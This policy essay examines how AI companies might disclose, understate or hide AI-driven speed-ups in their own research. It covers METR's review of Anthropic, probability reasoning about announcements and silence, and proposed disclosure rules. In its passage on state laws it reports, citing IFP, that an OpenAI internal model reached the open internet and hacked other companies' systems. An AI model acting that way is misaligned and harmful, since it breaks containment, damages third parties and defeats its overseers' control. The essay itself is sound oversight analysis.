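Staff have the best view of the acceleration, but their estimates of it are poor. Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra reaches a similar figure by reasoning that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so staff have to keep getting faster just to hold progress at double its old pace, and after several months they might need to be about ten times as fast. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both numbers are rough enough to match by chance.

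Counts of code can also be a poor measure of useful output. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, analysed Anthropic's report that its engineers were producing eight times as much code, and a reader of the analysis explained part of the reasoning. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, AI has not sped up that work, and they waste no code, they could at most double their output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that AI has also sped up the other half of the job, or that much of the new code is worth little. Another reader described a team that could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

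Hiring could also explain a speed-up. One researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor at Anthropic. That could be right for late 2025, when METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part. But a company that wants to keep AI acceleration quiet would also prefer this explanation, because growth through hiring is less alarming. Outsiders can count job advertisements, but they can't tell whether a new researcher is doing work that AI could not. A fall in the number of researchers is just as hard to interpret. When Anthropic moved staff from model-building to safety work in November, the change looked from outside much like what would happen if AI had made those staff unnecessary.

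How a company uses its computing power would be more informative, especially how much goes to automated research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A company hiding the scale of its automated research would do this, but so would one that spent embarrassingly little on safety or regarded its budget as a trade secret.

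METR did see data on training compute, and it is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. This rules out an excuse that would suit a company afraid of a takeover, since officials would find bigger data centres much less alarming than AI that builds AI. A company afraid of a race would be warier of using that excuse, because rivals might respond by buying more chips.

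### Thresholds and outside reviews

A safety threshold turns an uncertain estimate into a yes-or-no answer. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling. Cotra explains that the baseline is the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to its research.

The company decides which earlier period counts as sustained and when AI began to contribute much, and small differences in these choices can determine whether it reaches the threshold. If it now makes 20 units of progress a year, it reaches the twofold threshold against a baseline of 10, but its speed-up is only 1.8 against a baseline of 11. Reaching the threshold would attract rivals and officials, so a company that fears a race or a state takeover would lean towards the higher baseline.

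Anthropic's August statement that the speed-up was below two fits this pattern, since its private estimate was so close to two. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, so it hardly matters which side of two the best guess falls on. But Anthropic then warned investors in a public filing that it might soon cross that threshold, which a company determined to look slow would have avoided doing.

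The company's earlier judgment rested on weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Readers therefore could not check Anthropic's conclusion, though none of this proves it was wrong.

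Outside reviewers only partly solve the problem. In its assessment of the four companies, METR let each one withdraw silently at any time before approving the use of its private information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR disclosed all this, said it needs good working relationships with companies, and stood by its conclusions. Still, these concessions mostly make the published account vaguer and less alarming.

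According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's redactions from the later assessment removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would want these details most, because without them they can learn roughly how fast Anthropic is moving but have little basis for judging whether it will keep speeding up.

### How much to believe an announcement, or a silence

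A calculation shows how suspected secrecy affects the evidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has a large speed-up. Suppose also that a company without one falsely announces one 10% of the time, through error or salesmanship, while a company with one announces it 80% of the time if it is open and 20% if it is quiet.

Imagine 100 such companies. Thirty have a large speed-up and 70 do not, and 7 of the 70 falsely announce one. If all the companies are open, 24 of the 30 with a speed-up announce it. That makes 31 announcements, of which 24, or 77%, are true. Of the 69 companies that say nothing, only 6, or 9%, have a speed-up.

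If all the companies are quiet, only 6 of the 30 with a speed-up announce it. There are now 13 announcements, of which 6 (46%) are true. Of the 87 silent companies, 24 (28%) have a speed-up.

| Chance of a large speed-up | Open company | Quiet company |
|---|---|---|
| Before any news | 30% | 30% |
| After an announcement | 77% | 46% |
| After silence | 9% | 28% |

Silence from an open company is strong evidence that nothing much has happened, but silence from a quiet company is almost no evidence, because it would probably have said nothing in either case. Secrecy also makes announcements weaker evidence. Quiet companies make fewer true announcements, while the number of false ones stays the same, so a larger share of what the observer hears is false. An announcement from an open company multiplies the odds of a speed-up by 8 (80% divided by 10%), while one from a quiet company only doubles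 them.

An observer seldom knows whether a company is open or quiet. If the two seem equally likely, an announcement raises the estimate to 68% and silence lowers it to 19%. An open company therefore loses some credibility merely because people suspect it might be quiet.

Exaggeration makes matters worse. If companies without a speed-up announce one 30% of the time instead of 10%, they make 14 more false announcements. An announcement from an open company then raises the estimate only to 53%. An announcement from a quiet company lowers it from 30% to 22%, because companies without a speed-up are now more likely to announce one than quiet companies that have one. Silence from a quiet company raises the estimate slightly, to 33%. Exaggeration therefore does not cancel out understatement, and an observer facing both learns very little from either an announcement or silence.

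These percentages are invented, and real announcements contain more than a yes or a no. The detail can help a great deal, since false claims are harder to make when someone can check them. If checks cut false announcements to 2%, even a quiet company's announcement would raise the estimate to 81%. Silence can also be more informative than in the example if a company that usually publishes stops, as American physics journals did in 1940.

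### What the forecasters missed

Professional forecasters faced a real version of this problem in 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast when AI would automate coding at the leading companies. Their favourite new method takes the multiple by which AI speeds up software engineers, subtracts one, estimates how long the remainder takes to double, and projects this forward. If engineers are twice as fast with AI, the remainder is one. After one doubling they are three times as fast, and after two they are five times as fast. The resulting forecasts differed only slightly from the previous ones.

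METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed them a great deal. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI had made the company's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical pace, based on METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. As a rough check, if progress is 1.9 times the old pace, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which gives 1.7. The estimate would be 1.2 if the total were 1.3, and 2.6 if it were 3, and the 80% is also uncertain. If algorithms supply half of all progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to a progress multiplier of 2.4.

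Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% in the most aggressive version of the group's model. The forecasters study the subject professionally and already expected fast progress, so the miss suggests the public evidence was a poor guide. Their model may also have been wrong in other ways, and they had not settled which when they published.

Mowshowitz disputes that anyone had kept the acceleration secret. About six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and people inside the companies had been warning loudly that progress was getting faster. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. In Mowshowitz's view, outsiders had the right information and discounted it, much as the observer in the example discounts announcements from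 an industry known for hype. He has a good point about the headline figure, but the scores of the unreleased models, which made that figure harder to dismiss, came out only with METR's assessment.

The estimate of 1.7 is based on METR's figures, which are based on Anthropic's data, so an observer who counted all three as separate evidence would be far too confident.

A company that published its current speed-up from AI but hid its past ones could also make outsiders expect full automation too soon. Lifland and colleagues kept only those runs of their forecasting model in which the speed-up reached 1.7 in November. In the median run, AI that could replace a company's entire research staff arrived in February 2027. When they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 was slower than the growth in a typical run.

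### Google's two statements

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and an internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment. In an interview published the next month, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its gains.

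The October report describes AI as something people steer, and it credits an unusually good result to computing power and investment. This is much what one would expect from a company that feared a takeover, but innocent explanations are at least as good.

Google's two statements could both be true if they measure different things. The index compares Google's progress with its own past, while a "major factor" is something without which there would have been less progress. Suppose ideas have become harder to find, and without AI the lab would be moving at 70% of its old pace. If AI brings it back to 100%, the index rises steadily and shows no acceleration, even though AI accounts for 30% of current progress and the lab is moving about 1.4 times as fast as it would without AI. Kavukcuoglu may also have used "recursive self-improvement" loosely, to mean that AI helps engineers build the next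 model.

An October report could also be out of date by the time it comes out, because it describes earlier months and automation can spread as quickly as it did at Anthropic between March and August.

The written report in October, which had an index behind it, was probably more careful than the November interview, in which the head of the lab had good reason to sound ahead of the competition. Google may therefore have exaggerated in November rather than understated in October.

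Deliberate concealment is the least convincing explanation, because a company trying to hide self-improvement from the government would be unlikely to let its chief discuss it with a journalist. The difference in definitions probably explains most of the conflict. Google could settle the matter by publishing monthly values of its index. If the index was already speeding up before October, the report understated the acceleration. If it began to speed up afterwards, the dates explain the difference. If it stayed steady, Google was probably using two definitions.

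### Telling the motives apart

Outsiders can't tell a company's motive from its silence, because a company says nothing whether it fears a race, fears a state takeover, is guarding its methods, or has nothing to report. Stated reasons don't help much either. Those Anthropic gave for its redactions from METR's assessment could fit trade secrecy or race avoidance.

It is more useful to see which requests a company agrees to, because the motives concern different audiences and different information.

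| Request | Company fears a race | Company fears a takeover | Company guards its methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the progress multiplier to the government in confidence | Probably agrees | Probably refuses or understates it | Probably agrees |
| Publish the multiplier without the methods | Probably refuses | Probably refuses | Probably agrees |
| Show the government its methods in confidence | May agree | Probably refuses | Reluctant |

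A company's response to a request for a confidential report best distinguishes race avoidance from fear of a takeover. Suppose an observer starts by thinking that race avoidance, fear of a takeover and trade secrecy are equally likely motives. Suppose also that a company would agree to the report 80% of the time if it feared a race, 30% if it feared a takeover, and 60% if it were protecting trade secrets, since the supporting evidence might reveal some of them. If the company refuses, the chance that it fears a takeover rises from 33% to 54%. If it agrees, that chance falls to 18%, but the observer still can't clearly tell race avoidance, at 47%, from trade secrecy, at 35%.

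Asking a company to publish only the multiplier can show whether it is keeping quiet to protect its methods or because it fears a race. The number alone gives away little about methods, but a company that fears a race would still worry about publishing it. Anthropic agreed to roughly this request when it let METR publish the speed-up.

A company that doesn't fear a takeover can still fail the confidential-report test. It may refuse to report because it thinks officials will leak the figures or foreign spies will steal them. It may also expect its own government to respond by racing harder against China.

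A company that fears a takeover can also pass the test by briefing the president privately in the hope of winning protection. The company controls such a briefing, because it picks the official, the date and the figures. Regular reports are much harder to use this way if they go to an agency that can restrict the company and contain figures the agency has specified. Even then, the company could understate the figures, so its agreement to report proves little until someone has compared the reports with the company's own data.

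## Ways to disclose acceleration that answer both fears

A company that fears a race would rather tell its government than its rivals, while one that fears a state takeover would rather tell almost anyone than the government. The second company can't avoid this by going public, because officials would find out too. No disclosure rule will satisfy both companies, but the proposals differ in who learns what, so a rule can avoid alarming either one unnecessarily.

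| Design | Who learns what | Objection if the company fears a race | Objection if it fears a takeover | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public metrics | Everyone learns how much research AI does and how fast it is going | Rivals learn that automation pays | Officials learn it too | Choose a convenient definition |
| Public leaderboard of internal results | Everyone learns what unreleased models can do | Rivals get a target to beat | Officials see hacking scores before release | Put off the tests |
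| Delayed or pooled figures | Everyone learns the industry's pace, some months late | Rivals can partly work out the company's own figure | Officials may regulate the whole industry | Understate the pace to earn a longer delay |
| Confidential reports to government | Officials learn the figures | Officials may leak them or push for a national race | The feared body gets the evidence | Answer narrowly |
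| Embedded evaluators | A few outsiders see the evidence; the public gets their conclusions | Evaluators could carry secrets to rivals | Congress or a court could demand the evidence | Limit access, or redact |
| Sharing internal models with rivals | Rivals learn what the models can do | Rivals get the tool itself | Regulators must track every internal model | Serve a weaker version |

### Publishing the numbers

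In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, listed what it wants AI companies to publish about automated research. The list includes how often people step in when AI does a task, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Chan and colleagues propose similar indicators, including two for detecting the start of an intelligence explosion: the share of research contributions that AI makes, and gains in algorithmic efficiency. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so some senior people at the companies that would have to report are willing to argue for reporting.

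AI's share of the work only loosely limits how much AI speeds up research. In August, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. If AI did that work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). Any larger speed-up would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74%, and the share does not measure that help.

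The share is also easy to manipulate. If people write 40 changes to a company's code and AI writes 60, AI's share is 60%. Splitting each AI change into three smaller ones raises the share to 82%. If the company instead credits people with every change they edited, and they edited half of AI's changes, the share falls to 30%. A company could use either method without lying. Companies can also make honest mistakes. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a negative one.

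Gains in algorithmic efficiency come closer to measuring the progress multiplier. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability normally falls to a third each year, and this year it falls to a ninth, algorithms have made two years of progress in one. But that doesn't show AI was the cause. The company also chooses the comparison, so it can inflate the gain by comparing a new method with a poorly tuned old one, or shrink it by testing a method on small models when it mainly helps large ones.

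IFP responds to the fear of a race by arguing that publishing general technical metrics would hardly change who is ahead, because most leading companies in America and China already understand them. For figures about a particular company, IFP argues only that the public interest outweighs commercial sensitivity. A company that fears a race could accept the first argument and still refuse to publish its own multiplier. IFP would allow this, because it opposes legal mandates for these metrics and wants laws only on matters such as risk management and incidents. Publication would therefore be voluntary, and the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to publish.

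Outside testing does not replace disclosure by AI companies. IFP reports that in August, Anthropic's benchmarking suggested faster progress since the Mythos models, while benchmarking by Epoch AI, an independent research group, showed no recent speed-up.

A published number can also lose its caveats as it spreads. METR's estimate for Anthropic covered only well-specified tasks and came with a wide range. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized it as Anthropic developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This makes a company's fear of overreaction reasonable, but the company could publish the range more prominently instead of saying nothing.

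Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* proposes dealing with companies' reluctance to disclose by having them commit early. A company would promise to post a public leaderboard of its best internal results on every capability of interest once its models reach a set score on certain benchmarks. The dates on the leaderboard would let outsiders estimate the pace of progress even if the company never stated it.

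The trigger is the weak point because the company runs the tests, so it can postpone them or test a slightly weaker version of the model. A better rule would require tests on a fixed date each month, using the strongest model that any team relies on for research. A company that fears a takeover would still object strongly to a leaderboard that included hacking, since officials reportedly restricted Anthropic's models in June over their cyber abilities.

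### Late figures and industry averages

Companies could reduce both fears by giving their figures to a body that publishes only the average. Suppose five companies have multipliers of 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6 and 3. The public would see an average of 1.7 and could not tell which company was far ahead. But each company could use its own figure to work out the average of the others. The slowest would learn that the other four average about 1.8. The fastest would learn that the others average about 1.4, and therefore that it has a large lead. If only two companies took part, each could work out the other's exact figure.

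Averaging works better for a company that fears a takeover, because officials would have no published figure they could use to single it out. But the average also hides the multiplier of 3, the number the public most needs. The body could publish the highest figure without naming the company, but the industry would probably guess whose it was.

A fixed delay in disclosure hides more progress as research speeds up. A rule could instead limit how much progress a company keeps private. If the limit were three months of progress at the company's old pace, a company moving twice as fast would have to publish after six weeks, and one moving four times as fast after about three. Companies would then have a new reason to understate their pace, so someone else would have to check it. Even a short delay is a problem for companies that want a pacing agreement, because hidden progress makes cheating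 easier.

### Letting rivals use internal models

A proposal called internal model transparency would give rivals more information. Once a company began using a model for its own work, it would have to let researchers at other companies use the model too.

One company may be good at coding models and another at scientific ones. At present the first can use its coding model to build a better scientific model, so a company that falls behind in research automation risks falling behind in everything. If the second company could use the same coding model, the first would lose most of that advantage. The second might then spend its money on something else, such as scientific data, and let the first pay to develop the coding model. Companies would then have less reason to automate research as fast as possible, without anyone having to order them to slow down.

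This addresses the fear of a race by reducing the prize for winning, but it could make the race faster at first, because companies that are behind would get better tools. A slowdown is also easier to arrange among a few companies than among many. Companies would still want strong coding models because customers pay for them. If the rule covered only American companies, Chinese ones could keep automating while the United States gave up some of its lead.

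A company could get around the rule by giving rivals a weaker version or charging an absurdly high price. It could also share the model but not the software and computing power that let thousands of copies work together. Rivals would then learn what the model can do, but not how much faster its owner's research is going.

The fear of a takeover is a reason both for and against the rule. A government that seized one company would gain less if competitors had been using the same model, but enforcing the rule would require a regulator that knew about every internal model. Companies are unlikely to share voluntarily. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that sharing detailed information privately with competitors is very hard, socially and legally, and that companies mainly learn about each other's work from what they publish.

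*Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal for joint American and Chinese regulation of advanced AI, goes much further. Under the plan, according to Cotra (2026) in *Total research transparency would be nice*, everyone could see roughly anything that one AI researcher can see, and anyone could run the same experiments. That would end secrecy about both acceleration and methods. But the plan depends on an arms control deal and puts both governments in charge of the industry, so a company that fears the state would probably like it least of all.

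### What the law required by December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering acceleration. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

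A company could write a truthful summary without saying how fast its research is going. IFP found that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires any disclosure specific to automated research. It adds that neither law would have made OpenAI disclose that one of its internal models had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, and IFP thinks this protection could cover an employee who reasonably believes that automated research creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. An engineer who knew that AI had sped up research threefold, but had no reason to think this dangerous or illegal, would be in a much weaker position. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Understating the speed-up might break that rule if the company's safety argument depended on the understated figure, but such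 a case would be hard to bring.

Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Those that sign report to the EU's AI Office on how they assess and reduce their models' most serious risks. These reports centre on models that a company brings to market, so a model it keeps for research may escape attention for months. Chan and colleagues count the code among the reporting rules they find inadequate.

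Several federal bills would go further. IFP describes these three:

- The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research.
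- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would strengthen protection for employees who report dangers to public safety or violations of the law.

The incident bill comes closest to covering acceleration, but it concerns what a model can do, not how fast the company is progressing. The word "unprompted" also leaves a large gap, because a company could say its research agents always act on someone's instructions. On 30 November, Amodei was still offering only an early outline of a possible federal law.

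American companies that sell shares to the public must also describe material risks and known trends in their filings, and must not mislead investors. A large speed-up could count as material, but the company makes the first judgment and can often cover the subject with a general warning. Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, meaning that a doubling might be near, without committing to a figure. That same week Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

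Securities law can even give companies a reason to stay quiet. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements, but a half-truth can. A company that boasts about how much code AI writes may therefore have to add facts that a quieter company can leave out. Another rule stops companies from giving important news privately to analysts or shareholders who might trade on it, but it does not stop them from briefing the White House.

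None of these rules required a company to report its speed-up. They mostly govern what a company says about danger or money, so a company that considers its acceleration safe and words its filings carefully can keep the size of the speed-up secret.

### Embedded evaluators in practice

Embedded evaluators are meant to let outsiders check a company's figures without the company having to publish its methods. Chan and colleagues compare them to bank supervisors and to the inspectors that the US nuclear regulator stations at power plants. Those inspectors work for the state, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators.

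Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive access similar to that of employees. Six people from METR got workspace, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic said it was not publishing everything because some of the information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

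The most important change was to the right to publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an earlier, much weaker arrangement, and disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers may never learn that a vetoed review existed, whereas they at least know that something is missing from a redacted one if the evaluator can say so.

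The acceleration assessment was the first real test. According to Bot Mutiny, it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. Mowshowitz recounts that METR's staff even saw forecasts for a future model, though Lorica notes that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR responded to Anthropic's redactions with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

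This was a reasonable compromise for a company that fears a race, because rivals learned the approximate speed-up but few of the details. It works less well for a company that fears a takeover, because once evaluators have gathered the evidence in one place, others know what to ask for. Mowshowitz has already backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and wants legislators to see the full report.

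Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too small, too close to the industry and present only as long as Anthropic allows. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR took no payment for the assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

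Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its findings. METR has since said that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold in July, which a captive evaluator would probably not have said. But this doesn't answer the objection that Anthropic could end the arrangement. A company that feared bad news could decline to renew it, and only a law or a binding contract would prevent that.

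Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators too. Otherwise a company could hire friendly evaluators without anyone noticing. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, says expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The assessment at Anthropic fell well short of this standard because readers could not repeat the most important analysis.

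Elsewhere, METR's work with AI companies has been more like a series of visits. METR says that in its early 2026 pilot with four companies, it could read the internal models' raw written reasoning. It also lists Amazon as a past partner for such pilots. A month-long visit can show what a model can do, but measuring acceleration takes comparable data from many months.

### Reporting to a government that the company fears

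For a company that fears a takeover, the drawback of confidential reports to a government is that they inform the body that could take it over. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would send its reports to the Commerce Department, which in June cut off access to Anthropic's two best models with a single letter. IFP wants the government's AI testing centre, which is part of the same department, to place staff inside the companies and have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. That would make officials much better informed, but it would also let the government respond to a surprising number with an order more quickly.

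This objection is weakened by the fact that silence offers only limited protection. Officials can already demand information under the Defense Production Act, and the June order did not depend on knowing Anthropic's multiplier. But a regular report would give officials information they might not have thought to request, so the company would lose some of that protection.

One option is to put an independent body between AI companies and the government. American aviation has had a similar arrangement since the 1970s. Pilots report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate them, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. An AI evaluator could likewise hold the raw data and send officials only a few agreed figures. This would protect a company's methods well,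 but it would not hide the company's identity, because there are only a handful of leading AI companies, compared with thousands of pilots. Officials would easily guess which company had a multiplier of 3.

Congress could also limit what officials may do with the reports, for instance by forbidding their use in contract disputes. These limits would help against ordinary misuse, but officials cannot forget what they have read and may find another legal ground for the same action. A court can take months to stop them, as Anthropic found when it challenged its designation as a supply chain risk. Congress can also remove the limits in an emergency, which is when any takeover of an AI company would probably come. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records, and the Census Bureau later gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans around Washington.

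Sending the same report to several recipients at once does more to prevent abuse. If a congressional committee with members of both parties got the figures on the same day as the Commerce Department, the president could not quietly use them to favour one company, a danger Chan and colleagues raise. The reporting company would also lose the chance to win over the White House with a private briefing. But adding recipients increases the risk of leaks. If each recipient had a 5% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among five recipients would be about 23%.

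A company should therefore want more recipients if it fears a takeover and fewer if it fears a race. These aims conflict much less if the reports contain little that would help a competitor. The company could publish its multiplier with an honest range, let evaluators see the methods behind it, and send the executive and the legislature the same short set of checked figures. Rivals would then learn little new from a leak. The remaining drawback for a company that fears a race is the published multiplier itself, which Anthropic has already let METR reveal.
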